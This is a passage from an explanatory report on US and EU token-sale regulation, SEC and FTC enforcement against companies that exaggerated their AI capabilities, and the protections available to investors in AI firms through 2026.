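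The critics' case is strongest against the startup route. A person with an income of $50,000 and savings of $20,000 could put at most $5,000 into a Tier 1 or Tier 2 sale, but could put all $20,000 into a startup sale, where the SEC has reviewed nothing and the issuer publishes no accounts. Regulation Crowdfunding also lets a company raise $5 million a year from the public, but it limits what each person can invest and requires a registered platform. Studies of ICOs found that buyers mostly could not tell honest projects from frauds. The startup route's $5 million cap limits how much any one issuer can raise, but thousands of small sales could still add up to a large loss.

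The proposal would also stop states from requiring registration of these sales. State regulators had many crypto investigations open in 2018, when the SEC had charged very few issuers. A state that suspected a sham could no longer stop the sale simply because the issuer had not registered there. It could still bring a fraud case, but fraud is much harder to prove than a failure to register.

### The CLARITY Act

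A later SEC can undo an SEC interpretation or rule, and the March interpretation replaced guidance that the staff published in 2019. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*, Atkins says a law is needed to keep a "future rogue regulator" from reversing the changes. The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act, was meant to be that law. The House passed a version in July 2025. It would divide oversight between the SEC and the much smaller CFTC and give the CFTC most of the control, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

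Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, told NPR that tens of millions of Americans were buying products without clear oversight. Opponents thought the industry was choosing the weaker regulator. Minnesota's attorney general warned in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to preserve states’ ability* (2026) that the bill would weaken state cases against crypto fraud, and Arizona's attorney general joined 14 others in making the same appeal. According to FA-IQ's *Nasaa to Senate*, the association of state securities regulators asked senators to preserve the Howey test because it is also used against pyramid and Ponzi schemes unrelated to crypto.

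On 15 September 2026 a Senate motion to limit debate on taking up the bill failed 49 to 50; it needed 60 votes. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) notes that senators never voted on the bill's market-manipulation rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of its main supporters, renewed her case in November, arguing that it closes a token loophole Democrats had raised, according to Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026). Bills expire at the end of a Congress, so this one must pass by early January 2027 or start again.

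### The European Union's regulation

The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, and it became law in June 2023. Its rules for stablecoins applied from 30 June 2024 and the rest, including those for token sales, from 30 December 2024.

MiCA avoids most of the argument over Howey. It excludes tokens that already count as financial instruments, such as shares, and covers most other transferable tokens whether or not buyers expect a profit. An American lawyer would have to study Munchee's advertising to decide whether its token was a security, but in the EU Munchee would normally have had to publish a white paper whatever its advertising said. The same requirement applies to a company that wants its token to trade on an exchange, so the question that divided Torres and Rakoff matters much less.

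A company selling tokens to the EU public must publish a white paper describing itself, the project, the rights attached to the token, the technology and the risks. The company may not make claims about the token's future value, except to warn that it may fall. It must send the white paper to a national regulator at least 20 working days before publishing it. The regulator does not approve the paper, and the company must state this in the paper. No white paper is required for sales of up to €1 million in 12 months or for tokens that give access to a service already in operation. If the service doesn't exist yet, the public sale can last no longer than 12 months. Small buyers who purchase from the issuer can usually withdraw within 14 days and get their money back.

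Buyers can sue the company and its managers for losses from a misleading white paper, but they have to prove that it was misleading and that they relied on it when they decided to buy. That is harder than suing over a false American registration statement, and a buyer who never read the white paper would probably lose. Still, buyers can identify the company and the people liable and take them to court, which few ICO buyers could do in 2017.

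MiCA also requires exchanges and other crypto firms to hold a licence from one national regulator, which lets them serve customers in all 27 member states. Firms that already operated under national law had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get one. The licensing requirement fills the gap that the SEC's proposal leaves, but it also gives firms a reason to apply wherever the regulator is least demanding. In July 2025 the EU's markets authority, ESMA, found that Malta had not examined one applicant thoroughly enough before licensing it. That December the Commission proposed moving supervision of crypto firms to ESMA.

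### Token sales since 2025

Public token sales returned before the United States had any tailored rules. World Liberty Financial, a venture linked to President Trump's family, finished raising $550 million in March 2025, but its American buyers had to be accredited investors. In July the meme coin site Pump.fun, which barred American and British buyers, sold about $500 million of its own token in 12 minutes. The token fell below its sale price before the end of the month. Plasma, a blockchain for stablecoins, offered $50 million of tokens that summer, and buyers committed $373 million. In October another blockchain, MegaETH, received $1.39 billion in offers for roughly $50 million of tokens.

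Coinbase opened a token-sale platform in November 2025 and let ordinary Americans take part. Its first sale, for the blockchain Monad, offered $187.5 million of tokens and drew about $269 million from 85,820 people, an average of roughly $3,100 each. The average successful ICO during the boom had about 4,700 contributors.

Together these five sales raised about $1.3 billion, so the revival is still small compared with the almost $6 billion raised in June 2018 alone, most of it for EOS. Some terms have improved. Coinbase checks buyers' identities, fills small orders first and bars issuers from selling their own tokens for six months. The law requires the identity checks, but the other two protections are voluntary, and Coinbase could drop them if a rival attracted issuers with easier terms. Coinbase also earns fees from the issuers, the same conflict of interest that ICO rating sites had.

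### How long tailored rules took

The table counts from 1 September 2013, when the Mastercoin sale closed, to the first rule written for token sales in each place:

| Place | Rule | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Ban | September 2017 | 4 years |
| Malta | Virtual Financial Assets Act in force | November 2018 | 5 years 2 months |
| Liechtenstein | Blockchain law in force | January 2020 | 6 years 4 months |
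| European Union | MiCA's token sale rules apply | December 2024 | 11 years 4 months |
| United States | Regulation Crypto Assets, proposed only | August 2026 | 12 years 11 months |

Only China made new rules before the boom peaked. Malta's law took effect after fundraising had collapsed, and the EU's rules did not fully apply until six and a half years after the peak. Part of the delay was the time it takes to write law. MiCA took more than four years to go from the Commission's proposal to full application, and the SEC took six and a half years to turn Peirce's idea into a proposal. The SEC's DAO report, which only applied a test from 1946, came out six weeks before China's ban.

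## Cases over false AI claims, 2024 to December 2026

In the ICO cases, the SEC usually had to establish first that a token was a security. It has rarely had to do this with companies that exaggerate their artificial intelligence, because most of them sell ordinary shares or give investment advice. Lawyers call this exaggeration "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the exaggeration of a product's environmental benefits. The hard part of these cases is finding out what the software could do when the company described it.

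### Delphia and Global Predictions

The SEC settled its first AI-washing cases, against two investment advisers, on 18 March 2024. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had told clients that it fed their data into an AI that could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". Global Predictions, in San Francisco, advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts" and called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the AI it described and that Global Predictions' claims were false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, both without admitting or denying the findings.

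According to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*, Delphia admitted during an SEC examination in 2021 that it had no such algorithm. It corrected some of its disclosures but then repeated the claim, including in a 2022 press release. The SEC penalized Delphia more than two years after the admission.

### Presto

Presto Automation, a California company, sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The company went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company, and investors put in about $55.5 million at the time of the merger.

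In its order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the SEC found that every unit Presto installed ran on speech technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, until Presto began installing its own version. Presto's filings had called Hi Auto's technology "our technology". After the switch, Presto told investors in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. The software did turn the customer's words into text, but a worker in a place such as the Philippines or India read the text and typed in the order, and the software then read a confirmation back to the customer. The first version of Presto's own system needed a worker for every order.

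Presto also reported that at least 95% of orders went through without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. If a restaurant's employees stepped in on four of 100 orders, Presto's rate would be 96%, even if workers abroad had typed in all 100.

Internal messages showed that Presto executives saw the problem. In October 2022 one told colleagues not to quote an "automation rate" to customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that the company was telling investors about its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

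With messages like these, the SEC might have tried to prove that Presto knowingly misled investors. Instead, in January 2025, it settled for a charge that requires only negligence, along with charges over reporting failures. It imposed no penalty, taking into account Presto's cooperation and poor finances. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months before the settlement.

The investigation probably did more for investors than the order. After Presto learned of the investigation, it disclosed in filings from October to December 2023 that it depended on Hi Auto and used human workers. An analyst who covered the shares found out how many orders the workers were handling only from those filings.

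### Nate, Kubient and Joonko

Nate made a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any website with a tap. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) alleges that its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million between spring 2019 and December 2022 by telling investors that AI completed the purchases without human help. The SEC (2025) says in its complaint that he told one investor the app automated more than 90% of purchases, when contract workers were placing virtually all the orders by hand.

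If the allegations are right, Saniger knew the automation claims were false. According to SC Media, prosecutors say he restricted access to the dashboard that showed the real automation rate and told employees that the figures were a trade secret. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) adds that he allegedly had staff process investors' orders first so that the app seemed to work smoothly. If so, investors would not have discovered the false claims by testing the app before they invested.

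A news report questioned Nate's AI in June 2022. Saniger could not raise more money after that, and the company formally dissolved in January 2023, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The SEC and the Justice Department charged him in April 2025. He pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). A status conference was due on 5 November 2026. Quinn Emanuel expects this to be the first AI-disclosure case to go towards trial, which would be the first test of the government's theory before a judge or jury.

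Two earlier cases also led to criminal charges. Paul Roberts, who ran the advertising company Kubient, claimed in its stock market listing documents that its AI tool had prevented about 300% more ad fraud than competing products. The SEC said no data supported the claim. Roberts pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day. Ilit Raz, the founder of the hiring start-up Joonko, misled investors to obtain $27 million, according to the Justice Department's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors* describes the SEC's June 2024 suit against her as the first AI-washing case it filed without a settlement.

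### Cases brought in 2026

GenesisAI, a Miami start-up, planned an online marketplace where companies could buy and sell AI tools. From December 2019 to December 2024 it raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, an average of about $1,300 each, mostly through crowdfunding. The SEC (2026) sued the company and its founder, Archil Cheishvili, on 26 August 2026.

In 2019 GenesisAI showed investors a graph of revenue rising to $250 million in 2024. Actual revenue in 2024 was about $40,000, most of it from an email tool. The company set its own valuation at $7.5 million in 2019 and $204 million in 2022, when it took in about $8,000, mainly from hosting a conference. It advertised "over 25 partnerships", which were non-binding memoranda, some of which had expired by 2021. Unlike Centra Tech, which invented its partners, GenesisAI had real contacts but overstated them.

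The SEC charged only negligence. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) reports a settlement, subject to court approval, under which Cheishvili would pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000 plus interest. The total is about 2% of the money raised. GenesisAI had spent more than seven times that total on advertising with X, Google and Meta.

Other 2026 cases involved AI mainly as a label. In April, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a 10-count indictment against the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, which marketed itself as an AI-driven education company. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged misconduct as conventional accounting and securities fraud. Separately, the SEC (2026) accused Nathan Fuller of raising $12.3 million from about 150 people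 by promising, among other things, that proprietary AI bots would trade cryptocurrency for them.

Some promoters had no real business. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit against two shell entities whose promoters allegedly impersonated advisers at Raymond James and Citadel Securities in WhatsApp groups. More than 300 people lost $12.5 million to a trading platform whose AI signals did not exist. *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) puts the losses in such schemes at more than $15 million.

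### Why the old law was enough

Quinn Emanuel compares the AI cases with three earlier ones. Theranos raised more than $700 million on claims about a blood-testing machine that could run only a few of the promised tests. The lorry maker Nikola filmed a prototype rolling downhill to make it look as if it were driving under its own power, and Stimwave sold a medical implant with a non-working plastic part. In each case the SEC compared what the company said its technology did with what it actually did, and needed no rules specific to that technology.

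There was seldom any doubt that the investment was a security either. Nate's shares were securities regardless of what Saniger said about them. GenesisAI sold some investors a "simple agreement for future equity", or SAFE, which inspired the name of the SAFT that Kik used. The SEC dealt with the SAFE in one short paragraph, because the agreement converts into shares. The Delphia and Global Predictions cases fell under the Investment Advisers Act, which does not require the sale of a security. Fuller's joint-venture interests are the most similar to ICO tokens, because they are not on the statute's list of securities and probably have to pass the Howey test to count as securities.

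But the SEC can also no longer rely on its easiest charge, the sale of unregistered securities. Airfox and Paragon had no exemption from registration, so the SEC could win without showing that anybody had lied. A start-up that sells shares privately to wealthy investors, or to the public through a crowdfunding platform, usually has an exemption. The SEC then has to prove a false or misleading statement, and for that it generally needs the company's own records.

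### Present facts, forecasts and praise

A false or misleading statement matters in a fraud case only if it is material. Under the Supreme Court's test, as described in *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing "the total mix" of available information. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter.

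Suppose a company that sells software for answering customers' phone calls tells investors that its system resolves 90% of calls without a human. This is a statement of present fact, and investigators can check it against call records. If people handle most of the calls, the statement is false. It is almost certainly material, because a company that employs hundreds of call handlers has very different costs from one that runs software. If the chief executive had seen the records, the SEC can charge knowing fraud. If nobody had checked, it can still charge negligence under Section 17(a). Presto and Nate made claims of this kind.

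Suppose the company says, "Our system will resolve 90% of calls without a human by the end of next year." As with the forecasts in white papers, whether this is misleading depends on what the speaker believed and left out. If the rate has risen from 12% to 60% in a year, the forecast is reasonable, and stalling at 75% would not make it fraudulent. If the rate has stayed at 12% all year and the head of engineering has written that 90% is out of reach, the forecast is misleading.

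Forecasts also get extra protection in private lawsuits. Under a 1995 statute, a listed company is generally not liable for a forecast if it identifies it as one and warns of the specific risks, or if the plaintiffs cannot show that the company knew the forecast was false. The protection does not apply to SEC cases, first-time listings or private start-ups. The SEC sued GenesisAI over its graph, although the graph carried a note that the forecast was "not guaranteed".

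Finally, suppose the company says, "Our system is transforming customer service." Courts call this puffery, which is not material because nobody can measure it and investors expect companies to talk this way. But the sentence still implies that the system exists, so a company with no system has misstated a fact. Delphia's line about predicting which companies would "make it big" sounds like puffery, but it described an algorithm that Delphia had not built.

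Regulators can do the most damage to honest companies in the second category. The SEC faulted GenesisAI for having no commitments from customers when it published the graph, not for missing $250 million, although potential clients had expressed interest. Many start-ups forecast revenue before they have a customer, so a strict version of this standard would catch many ordinary pitch decks. The SEC's position is reasonable here because the forecast was large and the graph showed revenue beginning within months for a product still in testing. The defendants settled, so no judge tested the standard.

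In AI, an ambitious forecast is especially poor evidence of fraud. Professional forecasters commissioned by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in August 2021 expected the best AI to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. The actual score was 50%. Nate's basic idea was also sound. In January 2025, three months before the charges, OpenAI released an agent called Operator that could order groceries on ordinary websites, though users had to enter payment details themselves. A forecast in 2019 that AI would be able to shop online within six years would have been nearly right, but Saniger allegedly told investors that it already could.

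SEC cases about AI forecasts have to rest on what the company knew or left out at the time. Velikodny describes a case against Destiny Robotics, which promised a humanoid AI robot on a schedule the SEC thought unrealistic. The SEC also accused the company of misusing investors' money and hiding conflicts of interest, which is stronger evidence than a failure to deliver the robot on time.

### How long the SEC took

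The table measures the lag in two ways, because start-ups often repeat a claim for years.

| Company | False or misleading statements | First public action | Lag from first statement | Lag from last statement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | 2019–2023 | March 2024 | 4 to 5 years | Under 15 months | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | 2023 | March 2024 | Under 15 months | Under 15 months | $175,000 |
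| Presto | Nov 2021–May 2023 | Jan 2025 | 3 years 2 months | 20 months | None |
| Nate | Spring 2019–Dec 2022 (alleged) | April 2025 | About 6 years | 28 months | Case pending |
| GenesisAI | Dec 2019–Dec 2024 (alleged) | Aug 2026 | 6 years 8 months | 20 months | $50,000 |

The lag in the AI cases, measured from the last statement, is similar to that in the ICO registration cases, where it was mostly between 13 and 20 months from the end of the sale. The AI cases took far longer when measured from the first statement, because Nate and GenesisAI kept raising money for years, whereas ICO issuers usually finished selling within weeks or months.

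The SEC was also much faster against the ICO frauds. It sued Zaslavskiy in September 2017, while the boom was still growing, and PlexCoin's promoters within four months of their presale. Anyone, including SEC staff, could read an ICO's white paper, and the lies about diamonds or Visa were easy to check from outside. Nate's founder spoke privately to a small number of investors and restricted access to the dashboard that held the proof. Even after a news report questioned Nate's AI, 34 months passed before the charges.

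The SEC's delay is harder to excuse in the GenesisAI case, because the company's claims were on public crowdfunding pages. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so by August 2026 it could no longer seek one for the 2019 and 2020 revenue forecasts unless the defendants had agreed to an extension. Investors also had little left to recover, because the company had announced in January 2025 that it would stop developing its products.

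### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a law that bans companies from making deceptive claims to their customers. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and a company is supposed to have evidence for a claim before making it. The SEC's and FTC's work overlaps because a company that exaggerates its product to investors has probably done the same to its customers.

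In September 2024 the FTC announced "Operation AI Comply", a group of five cases. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen FTC cases over AI claims in 2025, many of them about marketing to other businesses. Workado, for example, had said that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but it was only 53% accurate in tests on general text. An FTC case like this one needs little evidence beyond a benchmark, because the claim is a figure for the tool's current accuracy.

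The FTC has also pursued vendors that supply deceptive marketing material for others to use. But in December 2025 it withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened AI innovation. Under Chairman Andrew Ferguson, the agency argues that its remaining cases help the industry because deceptive companies take business from honest ones.

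Advertisers also have a self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division, whose decisions are not legally binding. Fleischaker writes that the division keeps finding companies advertising features before releasing them, staging demonstrations that the product cannot consistently match, and supporting productivity claims with users' impressions instead of measurements.

### Private lawsuits

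Shareholders of listed companies can sue as a group in a securities class action. Cornerstone Research counted seven such suits over AI claims in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025, and Fleischaker reports that investors filed several more in 2026. Few of these suits have produced a ruling on the merits. Most securities class actions end in dismissal or settlement, and fewer than 1% reach a trial verdict.

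The main obstacle for investors is evidence. Under the 1995 statute, investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent before they can demand the company's documents. Presto's internal messages would have strongly supported a complaint, but an outside shareholder could not have seen them. Investors have an easier time suing over listing documents because they need not prove intent. In January 2025 a federal judge in New York let investors in the online marketplace GigaCloud pursue claims that its listing documents had overstated its use of AI.

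These suits do little for investors in private start-ups, who have no market price to point to and often no solvent company to sue. Nisli (2026) argues that the AI label has become a way of setting prices in private fundraising, so start-ups that exaggerate more get higher valuations. If so, some of the worst overstatements are made in private markets, which class actions hardly reach.

### What companies have to disclose about AI

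The SEC has no disclosure rule written for AI. In June 2024 its corporate finance staff said existing requirements could apply. The staff would look at whether a company described its own AI uses and risks and had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects. *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report separately on its material effects on internal operations and on consumers. The committee thought current disclosures were uneven.

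The SEC has not turned the recommendation into a rule. At the committee's December meeting, Chairman Paul Atkins defended the existing rules, saying they already let companies explain how AI affects their results, risks and business model. According to the lawyer Mayme Donohue, SEC staff apply those rules by writing to companies for details such as how they validated a model and which suppliers they depend on, and in 2026 examiners of advisers and brokers check claims about AI capabilities.

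A required definition of AI would have done little to help Presto's investors, because the company did use AI to recognise speech. They needed to know what "non-intervention" measured and how many orders people had typed in. A better rule would require companies that publish an automation or accuracy rate to explain how they calculate it and how much human work contributes to it. The rule could be short and would not need an agreed definition of AI.

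Velikodny wants the SEC to require audit trails for algorithms and to treat every unsubstantiated AI claim as automatically material. Audit trails would have shortened the Nate investigation, but automatic materiality goes too far, because a bank that calls a simple chatbot "AI-powered" has probably not changed any sensible investor's view of the bank.

In an interview on 30 October 2026, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports the interview alongside investors' fears of an AI bubble fed by circular deals, in which companies fund one another's purchases. Woodcock said his main concern was accurate disclosure of material information, "so that investors know what they're getting into". He named no company or filing. He is also interested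 in fraudsters who use AI to dupe people on social media, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

### Fewer cases and fewer staff

In February 2025 the SEC replaced the enforcement unit that policed crypto with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose responsibilities include fraud involving AI. The new unit had about 30 specialists, whereas the SEC had expanded the old one to 50 positions in 2022. Atkins told Congress in 2025 that the SEC's total staff had fallen from about 5,000 to about 4,200 in less than a year.

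The number of SEC enforcement actions fell by 40% in two years. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives 583 in fiscal 2024, 456 in fiscal 2025 and 348 in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. The 2025 figure was already the lowest in at least 20 years, according to Sidley's *SEC Enforcement FY2025 Results Signal Shift in Priorities* (2026).

The money ordered in SEC cases fell from $8.2 billion in fiscal 2024 to about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026. These totals exaggerate the decline because more than half of the 2024 figure came from the Terraform judgment, most of which the SEC could never collect. In fiscal 2026 the SEC returned about $731 million to harmed investors, nearly three times as much as the year before.

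The SEC's leaders say the old focus on case totals rewarded volume. The SEC (2026) criticised its predecessors for bringing cases over missing records and unregistered crypto firms without identifying direct harm to investors. It said fraud cases often take two years or more to show results. If that is right, the work begun in 2025 should start to appear in the figures for fiscal 2027. AI washing fits the new priorities well, since it is fraud and the SEC can usually charge an individual. But a smaller staff has to handle both fake trading platforms, where a few days' delay can let the money disappear, and technical disputes with some of the world's richest companies.

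The SEC hopes that software will make up some of the difference. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review. That could help with listed companies such as Presto, whose filings contradicted what its staff knew. It would have done little about Nate, which made its claims in private meetings and had no public filings to compare them with.

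## Investment in AI and the protection its investors have, 2022 to December 2026

Most ICO buyers sent their money directly to an issuer that had registered nothing with the SEC. Little of the public's money reaches AI companies that way. Large funds and wealthy people buy shares in private AI developers, while most other investors are exposed to AI through listed companies, often held in an index fund. AI investment is also much larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised more than twice as much in its November 2026 share offering as all ICOs from 2016 to 2019 combined.

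US law protects these investors to very different degrees:

| Route | Usual buyers | What the company must disclose | Main claim over a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private funding round | Funds, other companies, wealthy individuals | A short notice to the SEC, without accounts | Fraud |
| Listed shares | Anyone, often through an index fund | Audited yearly accounts, quarterly reports, prompt notice of major events | Fraud, with proof of intent |
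| Initial public offering (IPO) | Anyone who gets an allocation from a broker | A full registration statement | Misstatement in the registration, without proof of intent |
| Privately placed bonds | Large institutions | Whatever the buyers negotiate | Fraud |
| Pooled vehicle holding private shares | Wealthy individuals, or anyone if the fund is registered | Nothing public, or regular reports if the fund is registered | Usually fraud, against the vehicle |

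### Private rounds and pooled vehicles

The best-known independent AI developers raised their early money privately, under registration exemptions that most ICO issuers ignored. An investor putting in $1 billion can refuse to pay until it has seen the accounts, but the public sees very little. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June but had not yet published how much money it was making.

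A company can stay private for a long time even if many people have a stake in it. It generally has to start reporting to the SEC once its share register lists 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors, but a pooled vehicle normally counts as one holder, however many people have invested in it.

These vehicles have become a common way for individuals to buy into private AI companies. The organiser sets up a company that buys the shares, then sells interests in that company. An investor owns part of the vehicle and usually has no right to information from the AI developer. A second vehicle, with its own fees, may sit in between. In August 2025 OpenAI warned that it would not recognise transfers of its shares made without its consent, including sales through such vehicles, and that the buyers could end up with nothing.

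Registered funds disclose far more, but disclosure does not stop people from overpaying. Destiny Tech100, a fund that owned stakes in SpaceX, OpenAI and other private companies, listed in New York in March 2024. Within two weeks its shares had passed $100, although its assets were worth $4.84 a share in its last published accounts.

### The listings of 2026

Google, Microsoft and Meta were public companies long before they built large AI models. Specialist AI developers began listing in January 2026, when China's Zhipu and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong. SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, raised $75 billion in its June IPO. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, the largest IPO in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, and The Brussels Times'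 *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) describes it as preparing for a possible listing in 2027.

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October and noted that day that nobody could buy the shares until the statement took effect (Anthropic 2026). The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and the shares began trading the next day.

Investors learned things from Anthropic's filing that no ICO issuer had to tell them. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its growth had slowed in the third quarter, and its founders would keep control through a special class of share. It reported an $80 billion loss, which came from revaluing notes that were due to turn into shares, and Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the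 first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion. Working this out takes some patience, but the filing contains the numbers, and people are legally answerable for them.

Investors could also see how much insiders were selling. According to Anthropic (2026), existing shareholders supplied 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, or 2.4%. Many ICO issuers never told the public what early buyers had paid or when they could sell.

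Small investors took part on a much larger scale than they had in ICOs. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares in the offering for them, or up to about $16 billion at the offer price of $83.

Anyone who bought on the exchange paid more than the $83 offer price. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the following day at $88.91, so a buyer in the offering was up 7% and a buyer at the open was down 20%. Buyers of newly listed tokens in 2017 had a similar experience. If the prospectus turned out to be false, a court would treat the buyer at the open as having paid no more than $83, because the Securities Act caps damages at the offer price.

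### Borrowed money

AI companies and their suppliers also borrow heavily to build data centres. Large listed companies can sell registered bonds to anyone. Riskier borrowers, and companies set up to own a single project, usually sell to institutions that have at least $100 million invested in securities. The law presumes that these buyers can ask for the information they need.

In October 2025 Meta moved its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana into a joint venture that is 80% owned by funds run by Blue Owl Capital. The venture sold about $27 billion of bonds to institutions, and Meta rents the site. Most of the debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, so a shareholder who looks only at Meta's reported borrowing would miss it. Meta's filings do disclose the arrangement, along with a guarantee that covers part of any fall in the site's value.

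Pension funds, insurers and bond funds buy this kind of debt, so ordinary savers carry some of the risk. These savers do not see the offering documents and depend on fund managers to have read them. Most ICO buyers had no fund manager reviewing the offering for them.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

In a circular deal, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends much of it on the supplier's products. The most prominent example began in September 2025, when Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems.

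Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently told analysts that a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion went to Nvidia. For each gigawatt, Nvidia would invest about $10 billion in OpenAI and sell it about $35 billion of equipment. OpenAI would have to find the remaining $25 billion for the equipment elsewhere.

This can be a sensible deal for both sides. At a gross margin of 70%, Nvidia would make about $24.5 billion in gross profit on the equipment and still own the OpenAI shares. But its sales would depend partly on its own investment, so sales growth would be weaker evidence of demand than it looks. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both a customer and its investment.

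The letter never became a binding contract. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead.

American accounting rules don't forbid such deals. A supplier that pays a customer must subtract the payment from its revenue unless it gets something of equal value in return. If Nvidia paid $10 billion for OpenAI shares worth $10 billion, it could report the full $35 billion of sales. If the shares were worth only $6 billion, the other $4 billion would be a discount, and Nvidia should report $31 billion. The correct revenue therefore depends on the value of shares that have no market price.

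The accounting is simpler for the deal that AMD, Nvidia's main rival, made with OpenAI in October 2025. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, in stages, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips and AMD's share price reached certain levels. AMD gets no asset in return for these rights, so it has to deduct their value from its revenue on the chips.

Disclosure rules cover only parts of the problem. A listed company must report when a single customer accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, but it need not name the customer. It must describe its dealings with companies over which it has significant influence, which accountants normally presume when it holds at least 20% of the votes. Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.5% of OpenAI at the $852 billion valuation, well below that threshold. Companies must also explain trends and uncertainties likely to affect their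 results, but this rule leaves a lot to management's judgment.

No rule specifically requires a supplier to add up its sales to customers it has financed. Shareholders would learn more from seeing that total in each quarterly report than from a general warning about circular deals, and companies already have the records to calculate it.

### The fall in share prices in late 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that Nvidia dropped 14% on 20 November, leaving it 47.5%, or more than $2.5 trillion, below its record high of 6 October. Over the same weeks the Nasdaq Composite lost 17.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 11.6%. *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell a further 2.37% on 4 December and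 that Oracle, which rents computing power to AI developers, reached its lowest price in more than three years.

Somebody with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund on 6 October had about $8,840 by 20 November, without having decided to invest in AI. ICO losses, by contrast, fell mostly on people who had sought out tokens.

Part of the December fall came from news about OpenAI, whose shares the public could not buy. Its annualised revenue, the latest monthly figure multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target and hardly changed from two months earlier. Investors learned this from press reports because OpenAI publishes no accounts. Oracle gives its shareholders audited figures, but much of the information they need is held by OpenAI, a private customer with no duty to disclose it to them.

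A falling price does not show that anybody lied, because an honestly run company with accurate reports can lose value for ordinary reasons. Bomey lists several for the November sell-off, including tighter credit, doubts about AI spending, and midterm votes for moratoriums on new data centres. Interest rates mattered too, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) reported that markets were pricing in a 94% chance of a December rate rise.

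Investors who sue for fraud have to prove that the false statement caused their loss, which can be hard, as Nvidia's 7.81% fall on 4 December shows. The shares dropped after the news site Semafor reported that the company was expected to miss that day's deadline for its quarterly report. But according to The Brussels Times, two other chipmakers that were not the subject of Semafor's report fell about as much the same day, AMD by 8.02% and Broadcom by 7.82%. Most of Nvidia's fall could therefore have come from the news about OpenAI and the chip industry in general.

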